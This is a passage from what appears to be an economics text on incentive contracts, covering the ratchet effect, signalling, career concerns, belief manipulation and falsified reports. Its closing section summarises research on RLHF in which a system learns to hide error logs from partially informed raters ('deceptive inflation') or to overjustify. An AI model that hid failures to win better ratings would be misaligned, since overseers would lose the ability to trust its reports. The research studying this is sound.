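The firm has to be as reliable as the mediator in the proof, who does exactly what he said he would do with each report. Once a supplier has chosen 8 units for 24, the firm knows that the work costs 16 and that it is paying 8 more than necessary. The supplier is willing to reveal this only because the firm has already committed to limits on how it will use the answer. If the firm could rewrite the terms after hearing the report, it would pay 16 to a supplier that admitted low costs and order 6 units for 24 from one that claimed high costs. A low-cost supplier would then earn 12 by hiding its costs and nothing by admitting them.

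The firm and the supplier may also both want to revise the contract. When the supplier chooses 4 units, the firm learns that the supplier's costs are high, and two more units would add 2 to their joint gain. No court will stop them from agreeing to the extra units. But a low-cost supplier that expected this would pretend to have high costs, since it would then earn its cost advantage on 6 units instead of 4. So the firm has to refuse the extra units from a high-cost supplier to keep a low-cost one honest, just as it had to refuse to replace the adviser's risky fee with a fixed sum.

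### The ratchet effect

A buyer who contracts with the same agent every year uses what it learned this year to write next year's contract. Agents who expect good performance to bring tougher terms hold back, even if the buyer honours each contract in full. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied it in planned economies, where the planner revises a firm's incentive scheme based on its performance. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

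Suppose the supplier's unit cost stays the same for two years and both sides care equally about each year. Laffont and Tirole note that a principal who can commit for both years does best to offer the same scheme in each, ignoring in the second year what it learned in the first. This would earn the firm 40.

Now suppose the firm can commit for only one year at a time, and starts with the same menu. A low-cost supplier that honestly takes 8 units for 24 earns 8 this year. Next year the firm knows the supplier's cost, offers 16 for 8 units, and leaves it no profit. If the supplier takes 4 units for 16 instead, it still earns 8 this year. The firm then thinks the supplier's costs are high and next year orders 6 units for 24, on which the supplier earns 12. Over the two years, the supplier earns 20 if it pretends to have high costs, compared with 8 if it chooses honestly.

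The firm could make honesty worth 20 by paying 36 for the 8 units. But a high-cost supplier would then accept the larger order, make 4 after costs of 32, and refuse next year's terms. Both incentive constraints now matter, and adding them together shows that the two orders must differ by at least 6 units:

- Low cost: X − 2x ≥ Y − 2y + 12
- High cost: Y − 4y ≥ X − 4x
- Sum: 2x − 2y ≥ 12

The cheapest menu that fully separates the two kinds offers 36 for 9 units or 12 for 3. The 9-unit order is above the efficient amount, and the 3-unit order is well below it. The firm earns 13.5 in the first year and 25 in the second, when it knows the cost, for a total of 38.5. If it instead bought 6 units for 24 from either kind in the first year, learning nothing, and offered the usual menu in the second, it would earn 38 in total. With commitment, the firm would therefore earn at least 1.5 more than under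 either plan.

Separation gets harder as the future becomes more important. If the second period counts three times as much as the first, the two orders must differ by 18 units, but the plant can use at most 10. The firm would do better to buy the same amount from both kinds of supplier in the first period, without learning which kind it is dealing with.

Laffont and Tirole prove a stronger result for a regulator and a firm whose efficiency can take any value in a range. No first-period scheme can induce every type to reveal itself. If a scheme did separate them all, a firm could imitate a slightly less efficient one. It would lose almost no profit in the first period, because profit changes very little near the firm's best choice, and in the second it would earn a rent in proportion to the deception. When the range of possible efficiencies is narrow, the regulator's best scheme has types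 far apart in that range behaving alike, even though the best single-period scheme would separate them all. The proof assumes that the regulator cannot commit itself for the second period. Laffont and Tirole defend this assumption by pointing out that one administration cannot bind the next.

The revelation principle has to change when the principal cannot fully commit to future terms, because a principal who learns the agent's type will act on it. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) shows that a principal with one agent can still ask for its type and make honesty one of the agent's best choices, but the agent may still sometimes lie. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) restores honest reporting by separating what the agent reports from what the principal learns. The agent reports its type in private,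 and the principal sees only the resulting terms and a posterior belief about the type. That belief can be deliberately imprecise, so how much the principal learns is part of the design. This adds a constraint, since next period's terms must be ones the principal will want to offer given that belief. A principal who cannot commit to anything can only hear the agent's report and then choose what seems best.

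### Agents who want to be recognised

The low-cost supplier wants the firm to think its costs are high, but able job seekers usually want employers to know their ability. In 1973 Michael Spence showed how they might prove it through education, even if they learned nothing useful from it. He called this signalling. The informed side moves first by doing something that takes money or effort, and the other side draws conclusions from it before offering terms. In screening, the uninformed side moves first by offering a menu, as the firm did. Both work only if the choice that identifies one type would be more burdensome for the other.

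Suppose that half of all workers produce 2 and the rest produce 1, and that competing employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. A year of college costs an able worker 0.3 and a weaker one 0.6, and has no effect on output. If employers pay 2 to anyone with two years of college and 1 to everyone else, able workers go to college, because they keep 1.4 after its cost instead of earning 1 without it. Weaker workers don't go, because they would keep only 0.8. Employers are therefore correct to expect 2 from workers with two years of college and 1 from the rest.

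Laffont and Tirole explain why a signal can completely separate types of worker, while the regulator in their model cannot completely separate types of firm. A worker would lose about as much if employers thought them slightly weaker as they would gain if employers thought them slightly stronger. A regulated firm gains if the regulator underrates its efficiency, but loses nothing in the second period if the regulator overrates it, because it can refuse the terms and leave.

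Signaling can give employers correct beliefs and still leave every worker worse off. If nobody could go to college, employers could not tell weak workers from able ones and would pay everyone 1.5. With college, the weak workers get 1 and the able ones keep 1.4 after the cost of college. An able worker still does better by going, because employers would assume that a worker who skipped college was weak and pay 1.

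## Effort that changes what the principal learns about the agent

The workers in Spence's model knew their own ability before they chose whether to go to college. New recruits often know no more about their ability than their employers do, and both sides learn about it from the recruits' results. Holmström studied this case in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first published in 1982 and republished in 1999. His worker has no bonus contract. She works because her results today affect employers' beliefs about her ability, and therefore her future pay. Economists call such incentives career concerns.

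### Working to look able

In each year of the model, output is the sum of ability, effort and luck:

y = η + a + ε

A worker's ability η is fixed, and nobody knows it, including her. She chooses effort a in private, and luck ε is drawn anew each year. Employers see her output y and compete for her, so her wage equals the output they expect from her. *Career Concern and Adverse Selection Models* (Jiang, 2024) describes how employers form a conjecture â about her effort and subtract it from her output. The remainder, y − â, is ability plus luck if the conjecture is right, and employers use it to update their estimate of her ability.

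Suppose she works for two years. In the second year she has no future wage to influence, so she makes no effort, and her wage is simply her expected ability. If employers began with an estimate m, that wage is

w₂ = (1 − k)m + k(y₁ − â₁)

The weight k that employers put on the new evidence depends on how precise it is compared with what they already believed. k is the precision of one year's output divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of the prior, where precision is one divided by the variance. If the two precisions are equal, k is 0.5.

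One more unit of effort in the first year raises the agent's output by 1 and her wage next year by 0.5, which is worth 0.45 today at a discount factor of 0.9. If effort a costs her a²/2, the next unit costs her a, so she works until a = 0.45. The efficient level is 1, because each unit of effort adds one unit of output. She stops well short of it because employers attribute half of any unexpected output to luck and because she has to wait a year for the reward.

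Employers know this, so they expect effort of 0.45 and subtract it from her output, which makes their estimate of her ability right on average. Her effort therefore doesn't make her look abler on average, but she would be worse off if she stopped. If she made no effort while employers still expected 0.45, her output would be 0.45 lower and employers would blame her ability. Next year's wage would fall by 0.225, a loss worth about 0.20 today, and she would save only about 0.10 in effort. Employers could not expect zero effort either, because she would then put in 0.45, gaining about 0.20 in wages for about 0.10 in effort. Her effort matches what employers expect only if they expect 0.45.

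Economists call this signal jamming. The agent takes a hidden action to shift the evidence, and the other side allows for it. The agent continues anyway because stopping would look like bad news. Here the jamming has some benefit because the effort produces real output. The first-year wage includes payment for the 0.45 that employers expect. After subtracting its cost, effort adds 0.35 to the joint gain, compared with 0.5 at the efficient level.

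### How the incentive changes over a career

In a longer career, the first year's output affects every later wage, but its weight falls as other evidence builds up. With the same figures and a five-year career, effort is 1.03 in the first year, then 0.65, 0.39, 0.18 and finally zero. The worker slightly overworks when young and eases off later, when a single year can hardly change their reputation. Career concerns are therefore a poor substitute for a contract that pays for effort at its value, even though total effort over a career may be considerable.

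These figures depend on Holmström's assumptions that output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and that ability and luck are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, effort depends on the year but not on how well the worker has done so far. Heinsalu's (2018) *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* corrected some mathematical errors in the model and found that its results stay qualitatively the same.

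*Career concerns with exponential learning* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017) studies an agent who may achieve a single breakthrough, and whose effort helps only if the agent has the necessary skill. Wages and effort both rise and then fall with seniority, whereas Holmström's worker exerts the most effort at the start. Whatever the wages, the agent works "too little, too late". Firms can reduce this inefficiency by committing to future wages.

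Firms can also pay a bonus. Gibbons and Murphy added one to Holmström's model in 1992 and found that explicit incentives should grow over a career as uncertainty about ability falls. In the five-year example, the career incentive covers the whole value of effort in the first year and none of it in the last.

### When the job is the unknown

Holmström's worker benefits from looking able because she takes her reputation with her to any employer. Bhaskar (2012), in *Dynamic Moral Hazard, Learning and Belief Manipulation*, shows that learning gives the agent a reason to shirk when nobody knows how difficult the particular job is, rather than how able the agent is.

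Suppose the firm installs a new machine and hires an operator to run it. The machine is either easy or hard to run, and both sides think the two equally likely. On an easy machine, an operator who works meets the year's production target with probability 0.75, and one who shirks meets it with probability 0.5. On a hard machine, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. Working lowers the operator's utility by 2 units, and his outside option is worth zero whether the machine is easy or hard. The firm can commit to the operator's pay for only one year at a time.

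If they had only one year together, this would be the same hidden-action problem that the firm faced with its construction manager. Working raises the chance of success by 0.25, and the operator will work only if success is worth at least 8 units more to him than failure. The cheapest contract that achieves this gives him 5 units of utility for meeting the target and −3 for missing it. (Utility is measured relative to his outside option, so a negative figure means low pay.) If he works, he succeeds 62.5% of the time, and his expected utility after subtracting the cost of effort is zero.

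Before the second year, the firm uses the first year's result to update its belief about the machine. Assuming that the operator worked, it raises the probability that the machine is easy from 0.5 to 0.6 after a success and lowers it to 0.33 after a failure. After a success, the second-year contract gives the operator 4.8 for meeting the target and −3.2 for missing it. After a failure, it gives him 5.33 and −2.67. The terms are better after a failure because the firm thinks the job is harder and must offer more to match his outside option.

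Now suppose the operator secretly shirked in the first year and missed the target. He knows the failure was partly his own doing, so he puts the probability of an easy machine at 0.4, while the firm puts it at 0.33. His expected gain from the new contract would be zero if the firm were right. By his own estimate, he will succeed more often than the firm expects, so his expected gain is 0.13.

If he shirked and met the target anyway, he is again more optimistic than the firm. Success without effort is stronger evidence of an easy machine than success with it, so he puts the probability that the machine is easy at 0.67, while the firm puts it at 0.6. He again expects to gain 0.13. The one-year contract made him indifferent between working and shirking, so this extra gain is enough to make him shirk. Economists call this belief manipulation, because he can profit from the firm holding a belief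 that he knows is wrong.

### Why the deviation always pays

In this example, the operator ends up more optimistic than the firm after either result. That does not always happen, but Bhaskar proves that secretly shirking in the first year still raises the agent's expected second-year payoff, as long as results that point to high effort also point to an easy job.

The proof compares the two sides' average beliefs. The operator knows he shirked and updates correctly, so his probability of an easy machine still averages 0.5 over the possible results. The firm interprets the results as if he had worked. Bad results are therefore more common than it expects, and its probability averages only 0.43. Because the operator's average is higher, his probability must be higher than the firm's after at least one result. After that result, the firm offers a contract that would leave him nothing if its belief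 about the job were right, but he expects to do better because he thinks the machine is more likely to be easy.

After other results, he may be more pessimistic than the firm. He would then lose by accepting its contract, so he refuses and takes his outside option. That is all he would have received if he had worked in the first year, since the firm never leaves an honest operator any surplus. He therefore keeps the gains from the firm's mistakes and avoids the losses.

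Both possibilities arise if effort helps only on an easy machine. Suppose an operator succeeds with probability 0.75 if he works and the machine is easy, and with probability 0.25 otherwise. An operator who shirks learns nothing from the result, so he still puts the probability that the machine is easy at 0.5. If he succeeds, the firm raises its own estimate to 0.75, its terms become too harsh for him, and he leaves. If he fails, the firm lowers its estimate to 0.25. It then doubts that effort will make much difference, so it doubles the gap in utility between success and failure to 16 to keep him working. The operator expects to gain 2 from that contract, and he fails with probability 0.75 when he shirks, so shirking is worth 1.5 to him in the second year.

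### A rent that nobody collects

Bhaskar and Mailath call the expected gain from misleading the principal the future information rent from shirking. In Bhaskar and Mailath (2018), in *The Curse of Long Horizons*, it enters the incentive constraint as an additional cost of effort:

(expected utility of pay if the agent works) − (expected utility of pay if he shirks) ≥ c + W

Here c is the cost of effort, which is 2 for the operator, and W is the future rent. In the first example, W is 0.13, so the firm must widen the first-year gap from 8 to 8.53. In the second, W is 1.5, so the gap must be 14.

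Once the firm has done this, the operator works and never collects the rent. His beliefs and the firm's stay the same, and his average utility is still what he could get elsewhere. The firm bears the whole cost because it must compensate him for the extra risk. If he has the construction manager's square-root preferences, this compensation rises with the square of the gap, so widening the gap from 8 to 14 roughly triples the compensation.

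This differs from the ratchet effect with the component supplier because the supplier knew its costs from the beginning, while the operator starts with no private information and gets some only if he shirks. Bhaskar and Mailath cite workplace studies by Mathewson (1931), Roy (1952) and Edwards (1979), which document workers holding back output to influence what the firm believes. Holding back output fits both accounts, since a worker who knew from the start that the job was easy would also have reason to do it.

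### What happens in longer relationships

Bhaskar and Mailath find that the required incentives keep growing with the number of years the firm and the operator work together, even though more years should help the firm, because both sides learn about the machine and any disagreement between them fades. The table gives the first-year gap in utility for the two examples, assuming that the firm wants the operator to work every year and that he does not discount the future.

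| Length of the relationship | Effort helps equally on either machine | Effort helps only on an easy machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 8 |
| 2 years | 8.53 | 14 |
| 3 years | 9.07 | 26.75 |
| 4 years | 9.60 | 55.8 |

Bhaskar's table has higher figures for four years, 11.0 and 69.4, because his calculation leaves out the pay an operator loses if he keeps shirking in later years. Including this loss slows the growth, but the figures still rise.

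The growth occurs because stronger incentives in one year require stronger incentives the year before. The firm must pay more for success in the second-to-last year to deter the operator from misleading it about the last one. The more the firm pays for success, the more the operator gains from knowing that success is more likely than the firm thinks. This makes misleading the firm a year earlier more profitable, so the firm has to strengthen that year's incentives too. Bhaskar and Mailath check this explanation in a class of examples in which the firm ignores the problem and offers the ordinary one-year contract every time. The total gain from misleading the firm then stays below a fixed limit, however long the relationship lasts.

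They prove that, with the feedback, the rent grows at least in proportion to the number of years remaining. The proof assumes that an easier job changes the chances of each result in the same way as more effort does, which is always true when only two results are possible. The expected wage also rises at least in proportion to the horizon, and for square-root preferences it rises with the square of the horizon. In a long enough relationship, the firm therefore does better to give up on effort in some years and pay a flat wage.

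Choosing those years is complicated. Bhaskar and Mailath use the first example's probabilities in a case where a new principal arrives each year and the agent stays. When both sides start out 65% confident that the job is easy, the first principal asks for effort if the agent will be there for one, two or four years, but not if he will be there for three or five. An agent gains from a principal's mistake only in a year when his pay depends on results. If the next principal is likely to pay a flat wage, the agent gains little by misleading her, so making him work now is cheap.

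### Too much effort instead of too little

The operator could only work or shirk. In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Bhaskar (2013) lets the agent choose any effort level from a minimum to a maximum, and finds that the firm may be unable to get the agent to choose any level between those two.

Suppose the firm wants moderate effort in the first year. An operator who does slightly less expects to gain next year by misleading the firm, so the first-year bonus must be large enough to offset both the effort he saves and that future gain. But a bonus that large always tempts him to do slightly more than the firm wants, because he would collect it more often and it would more than reward the extra effort. The extra effort would also leave the firm too optimistic about the machine, so next year's terms would be too harsh, but he can refuse them.

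The difficulty disappears if the operator has something to lose by leaving. Bhaskar shows that a firm can obtain moderate effort if it gives the operator enough surplus each year and the cost of effort rises steeply enough. The surplus costs the firm money, but it gives the operator a reason to care about misleading the firm in either direction.

### What a firm can do about it

Committing to future terms is the standard remedy for the ratchet effect, but it helps less here. Bhaskar shows that a two-year contract reduces the incentive to shirk only if some results would leave the operator more pessimistic than the firm. After those results, the contract makes him stay and bear the loss when he would otherwise leave. In the first example he is more optimistic than the firm after every result, so he would never have left. A long contract still lets the firm spread his pay more evenly over time,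 but the firm could also do this by renegotiating at the end of the first year.

The firm could also shorten the relationship. Bhaskar mentions that the Tata group in India moves its tea plantation managers after three years, even though they must then learn about a new estate. A shorter stay gives a manager less time to profit from the firm's mistakes. Bhaskar allows that the policy may have other explanations, and it is only weak evidence for this one.

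The firm can also set terms under which the operator works only some of the time, which leaves it unsure whether he worked. After a success in the second example, he may have worked and now think the machine is probably easy, or he may have shirked and be less optimistic. To keep an operator who shirked, the firm must offer terms that would leave a surplus to one who worked, and the prospect of that surplus rewards work in the first year. But the operator sometimes shirks, so the firm gains only if it saves more on pay than it loses in output. This cannot help in the first example, because the surplus would always go to an operator who had shirked.

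### When looking good is worth more than looking unlucky

Holmström's worker tries to raise the market's opinion, while Bhaskar's operator tries to lower the firm's. Bhaskar and Mailath combine these incentives by letting the outside option depend on what everyone has learned. Suppose the unknown is now the operator's aptitude instead of the machine, with the same probabilities as in the first example. Other employers would give him extra utility of Λ if they were sure he had the aptitude, and a share of Λ proportional to the probability they assign to it if they were unsure.

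Shirking now lowers the public estimate of the agent's aptitude from 0.5 to 0.43 on average, so his outside option next year falls by 0.067Λ. He still gains 0.13 from knowing more than the firm does. The two effects cancel when Λ is 2. The firm must offer stronger incentives than in a one-year job if Λ is below 2, and can offer weaker ones if it is above 2. If Λ is more than 32, a flat first-year wage is enough to make him work, because he wants to protect his reputation elsewhere.

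The direction of the incentive therefore depends on how much other employers value what the agent's results reveal. A consultant whose successes win new clients is closer to Holmström's case, while an operator who has learned to run one firm's unusual machine is closer to Bhaskar's.

### When a vague evaluation is better

So far, the firm has learned from results that the agent also sees. In other cases, the agent depends on the firm to find out how well he has done. A call centre worker, for example, may learn whether customers were satisfied only from whether he gets a bonus. Ostrizek (2022), in *Vague by Design*, finds that the firm may do better to discard good evidence and make such an evaluation less accurate.

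In Ostrizek's model, an agent works for two years, and neither side knows at the start whether he is well suited to the job. Effort makes more difference if he is, so the more confident he is that he is well suited, the smaller the bonus he needs to work. Suppose that working lowers his utility by 1 and raises the chance of good output from 0.05 to 0.9 if he is well suited, but only from 0.05 to 0.1 if he is poorly suited. If both sides think the two equally likely, they expect effort to raise the chance by 0.45, so the bonus for good output must be worth 1/0.45, or about 2.22 units of utility.

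With an accurate evaluation, the agent's probability of being well suited rises to 0.9 after good output and falls to 0.1 after bad output. In the second year he needs a bonus worth 1.30 after good output and 7.69 after bad output, an average of 4.50. Good news reduces the bonus by less than bad news increases it, so the firm would prefer him to start the second year knowing less. But it cannot reward good output in the first year without telling him something about that output.

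Ostrizek proves that, under certain conditions on the agent's preferences, the best first-year evaluation has two grades and is what he calls "tough". Bad output always gets a bad grade, and good output sometimes gets one too. With square-root preferences, which meet his conditions, the firm in this example does best by giving a bad grade to about one good result in five. The table compares this with an accurate evaluation and with a lenient one that gives a good grade to one bad result in five.

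| First-year evaluation | First-year bonus | Average second-year bonus | Compensation for risk over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.22 | 4.50 | 5.73 |
| Tough | 2.78 | 3.05 | 4.14 |
| Lenient | 2.78 | 3.98 | 5.62 |

Either kind of error weakens the link between effort and the first-year bonus, so the bonus has to be larger. The tough evaluation saves far more in the second year because it makes a bad grade less discouraging. An agent who gets one knows he may have done well, and puts the probability that he is well suited at 0.23 instead of 0.1. The lenient evaluation leaves a bad grade as discouraging as before. It makes a good grade less encouraging, but an agent with a good grade was already cheap to motivate. The tough evaluation involves no deception, since the agent knows how the firm awards its grades.

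This result does not contradict the informativeness principle, under which the firm should use any signal that adds information about effort, because the principle applies to a single contract and takes the agent's beliefs about his job as given. In the final year of Ostrizek's model, when nobody's later beliefs matter, the best evaluation is fully accurate, as the principle implies. In the first year, the evidence that the firm needs to reward effort also teaches the agent about himself, and this learning can cost the firm more than it saves by having better evidence of effort.

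The result also depends on what the agent and the firm can observe. The agent must have no other way to find out how good his output was, which is more plausible for customer satisfaction than for sales. The firm must also be unable to keep the results secret and pay him based on them at the end. If it could do that at no cost, it would measure everything accurately and tell the agent nothing until he had finished. Ostrizek's main model also assumes that the firm can see effort, which rules out belief manipulation, but cannot write it into a contract. He shows that the best evaluation is still tough when effort is hidden. He suggests that the model fits the harsh treatment of new associates in law and investment banking, but he does not test it.

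Noise would reduce effort in Holmström's original model, where the worker has no bonus and relies on employers to notice her output. If the variance of luck doubled, employers would put a weight of one-third on the first year's output instead of one-half, and her effort would fall from 0.45 to 0.30. Ostrizek notes that Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) found exceptions in career-concerns models where effort and ability do not simply add together. In those models, a noisier measure can make effort count for more.

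## Effort spent on appearances

Holmström's worker built her reputation with employers by producing more. Other agents can improve the record without improving the work. The construction manager did this when he had late plants certified as open, and a chief executive can do it by booking next year's sales in this year's accounts. Economists call this falsification or manipulation. It resembles Holmström and Milgrom's multitasking, except that one of the tasks is worth nothing to the principal.

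### When a bonus is worth earning

In the earlier example, the firm offers a manager with no savings a bonus of 25 if his plant opens on time, because hard work costs him 10 and raises the chance of opening on time by 0.4. In a variation, any manager whose plant opens late can buy papers showing that it opened on time, whether or not he worked hard, and the firm sees only the papers.

If the papers cost more than 25, nobody buys them and the contract works as before. If they cost 15, a manager with a late plant buys them and keeps 10 of the bonus. Lateness then costs him only 15, so hard work gains him 0.4 × 15 = 6 on average, which is less than the 10 it costs, and he coasts. A bigger bonus does not help, because even with a bonus of 50, a late plant costs him only the 15 he spends on papers. He therefore has reason to work hard only if the papers cost at least 25.

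When the papers cost 15, a firm that offers 25 pays it for every plant, including the late ones. It could instead pay 25 for a punctual plant and 10 for one that the manager admits is late. He would end up with the same amount for each plant as he does now and have the same incentives, while the firm would save 15 on every late plant. Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, uses this step to prove that if the cost of faking is proportional to the size of the lie, the best contract is manipulation-proof, meaning that it leaves the agent no reason to fake.

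In Lauzier's version, an entrepreneur secretly borrows money and puts it into the business to make profits look higher. If the interest rate is 10%, adding 100 to reported profit costs the entrepreneur 110, so the entrepreneur's pay must not rise by more than 110 when reported profit rises by 100.

### When the best contract tolerates lying

This argument fails if big lies cost disproportionately more than small ones. Suppose a firm pays its manager 30 for high profit and nothing for middling or low profit. Overstating profit by one grade costs the manager 12, and overstating it by two grades costs 40. A manager with middling profit claims that it was high and keeps 18. The firm could stop this by paying 18 for middling profit, but a manager with low profit would then claim that it was middling and keep 6. Under the original contract, any lie would have left him worse off. Because he now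 keeps 6 instead of nothing when profit is low, he has less reason to work. The firm may do better to tolerate the first lie.

Small lies often cost the liar almost nothing. Suppose that effort a adds a to profit and costs the manager a²/2, and that overstating profit by z costs him z²/2. If he receives a share s of reported profit, he sets both a and z equal to s. A fixed payment between him and the firm makes him just willing to accept the contract, so the firm keeps the real profit minus the costs of his effort and lying.

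| Manager's share of reported profit | Real profit | Overstatement | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If lying were impossible, the best share would be 1 and the firm would gain 0.5. With lying, the best share is 0.5, and half of the reported profit is false. Lying stops completely only if the share is zero, but then the agent does no work either.

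Lacker and Weinberg studied costly falsification of this kind in 1989, where the agent reports a result that the principal cannot verify but incurs a cost by lying. Crocker and Slemrod applied the idea to managers' pay in 2007. As Lauzier summarises their result, when small lies cost little, preventing every lie would require completely flat pay, so the best contract weakens incentives and accepts some falsification. His own model shows that the best contract may involve lying even if every lie is costly. The firm accepts the lying when strong incentives make the manager so much more productive that he seldom has a result worth disguising.

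Studies of company accounts consistently find that chief executives with more incentive pay do more to make their reported profits look better. Some economists argue that good contracts would produce this pattern. But the correlation cannot show whether boards expected the manipulation and judged it worth accepting, or never considered it.

### A principal who believes the report

The firm in the table knows that half of the reported profit is false and sets the terms accordingly. As with signal jamming, the agent distorts the evidence without deceiving anyone. Economists often call such a principal Bayesian because it interprets each report in light of what it expects the agent to do, whereas a credulous principal takes the report at face value.

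Suppose a credulous firm makes the manager the offer that would be best if nobody lied. He receives all the reported profit and pays the firm a fixed 0.5 for the job. He produces 1 and reports 2. The firm collects 0.5 from him and 1 in real profit but pays him 2, so it loses 0.5. The Bayesian firm gains 0.25 from the same manager. The credulous firm may not notice its loss for some time, and may think the manager is unusually able, because its books show profit of 2, pay of 2 and the fixed 0.5 it expected to gain.

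### Good reports and growing suspicion

Manipulation can still hurt a Bayesian principal because it makes reports less informative. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) studies an investor who funds a startup. Only the startup knows whether it is good or weak. The investor watches a noisy stream of reports, such as figures for new subscribers. A good startup's reports show growth at a fixed average rate. A weak startup's reports show no growth unless it pays to inflate them, by any amount up to a good startup's rate.

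The reports earn the investor nothing directly, and she uses them only to decide whether to withdraw. She can withdraw only at random times, like a fund that must wait for a board meeting. The startup wants her to keep funding it.

A weak startup never imitates a good one completely. If the investor expected it to, she would ignore the reports, and the startup would save its money. How much it inflates depends on the investor's suspicion, meaning the probability she gives to its being weak. In a numerical example, Ekmekci and colleagues find that a weak startup inflates nothing while suspicion is below 0.195, because its funding is safe. It then inflates more and more until suspicion reaches 0.565, when the investor decides to withdraw at her next opportunity. Beyond that point it gradually gives up, and it stops inflating altogether at 0.633. Solving the model with their figures gives the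 following values:

| Probability that the startup is weak | Inflation by a weak startup, as a share of a good one's growth | Average reported growth, as a share of a good startup's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.195 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0.565 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.633 | 0 | 0.37 |

The last column averages over good and weak startups. As suspicion grows, reported growth first falls because the startup is more likely to be weak, then rises because weak startups inflate their numbers so heavily. It peaks just as the investor decides to leave.

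Ekmekci and colleagues think this may explain some well-known corporate failures. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain, reported selling 470% more items in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier, and by the following April it had admitted fabricating sales data. Theranos, a blood-testing company, claimed annual revenue of $100 million in 2014, but the true figure was $100,000. These cases fit the model, but they are famous because the companies collapsed, so we cannot tell from them how often a suspected company with strong reports turns out to be sound.

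If the investor can act quickly, reducing the noise in the reports helps her only up to a point. A weak startup has more to fear from precise reports and inflates them more, which eventually cancels the benefit. In the example, an investor who starts at even odds would gain 0.4 on average if she learned the startup's type immediately. She does best with reports that are somewhat noisy. She gains nothing if they are pure noise, and almost nothing if they are almost free of noise, because she still learns something about the startup but never enough to change her decision.

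The investor may also do better with fewer opportunities to withdraw, because a startup in less danger of losing its funding has less reason to inflate its reports. If those opportunities are rare enough, more precise reports do help her. The result assumes that greater precision does not make reports harder to inflate. An audit that made them harder to inflate would reduce the startup's incentive to do so.

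### A rater who sees only part of the work

The investor works out what a weak startup would do and discounts its reports. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training AI systems on human judgements, includes no such discount. Developers ask people to compare a system's outputs, fit a model that predicts their preferences, and adjust the system until it scores well on that model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when these people see only part of what the system did.

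Let G(s) be the true value to the rater of a sequence of events s, and let o(s) be the part she observes. She forms a belief B about what happened and rates the sequence by its expected value under that belief:

G_obs(s) = the sum over every possible sequence s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

The training method treats the ratings as if the rater had seen everything. It therefore favours the policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs, whereas the rater would want the one with the highest average G. Lang and colleagues call these averages J_obs and J.

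In their main example, a system has to install a graphics driver and then a package called CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. The driver is worth 1 to the user and CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA costs 5, or 6 if the system hides the error message. The rater sees only a log of the installation. If the log shows the driver but doesn't mention CUDA, either the system stopped after the driver or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The rater's suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure. The table shows J and J_obs for each policy in two cases:

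| Policy after installing the driver | J, with success chance 0.5 and suspicion 0.5 | J_obs, same case | J, with success chance 0.1 and suspicion 0.9 | J_obs, same case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success and suspicion are both at 0.5, the best policy is to try CUDA and log any error, but training favours hiding the error. A visible failure gets a rating of −4, while a log that doesn't mention CUDA gets −2 because the policy may not have tried it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: compared with the best policy, a policy scores higher on J_obs and makes the rater overestimate the results by more on average. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

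When a CUDA installation is unlikely to succeed and the rater strongly suspects that a missing log hides a failure, the best policy is to install the driver and stop. Training instead favours attempting the CUDA installation, because an openly logged failure looks better to the rater than no log. This is overjustification, in which the policy reduces the rater's underestimation of the results but has a lower true value.

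Lang and colleagues prove that if this kind of training selects a policy that is not truly the best, at least one of these two failures must occur. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. A policy's apparent value (J_obs) minus its true value (J) equals the rater's average overestimation minus her average underestimation. This difference is larger for the selected policy than for the best one, because the selected policy looks at least as good but is worth less. The rater must therefore overestimate the selected policy by more, underestimate it by less, or both.

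### Why suspicion alone is not enough

If the chance of success is 0.5, a suspicion above 5/6 would make training favour honest logging. But if the chance is below one-third, no fixed level of suspicion makes training favour stopping. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because it produces the same log when CUDA fails and a welcome success when CUDA works.

The right level of suspicion depends on the policy. A rater who knows the policy and updates correctly can account for what the system hides. If the system hides errors, she knows that whenever CUDA is missing from the log, there was a hidden failure. In the first case, J_obs for hiding errors then falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3, below the 3.5 for honest logging. If the system always stops after the driver, she knows that it has hidden nothing, so in the second case stopping gets the highest score, 1. Lang and colleagues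 prove that J_obs always equals J for such a rater, although they consider the assumption unrealistic.

Both this rater and the Bayesian investor take manipulation into account, but the investor has to infer the startup's strategy and would not see a secret change in it. The rater's opinion changes as soon as the policy does, so manipulation cannot bring any benefit.

Developers could instead leave the rater's mistaken beliefs in place and correct for them during training. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training chose the wrong policy in all four test cases. Corrected training chose the right one in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case where success and suspicion are both 0.5. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was set to hide errors, so nobody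 could tell from the ratings which setting the user preferred. With real raters, developers would also have to find out what each rater believes about the parts of the work that raters cannot see.

### An experiment with human raters

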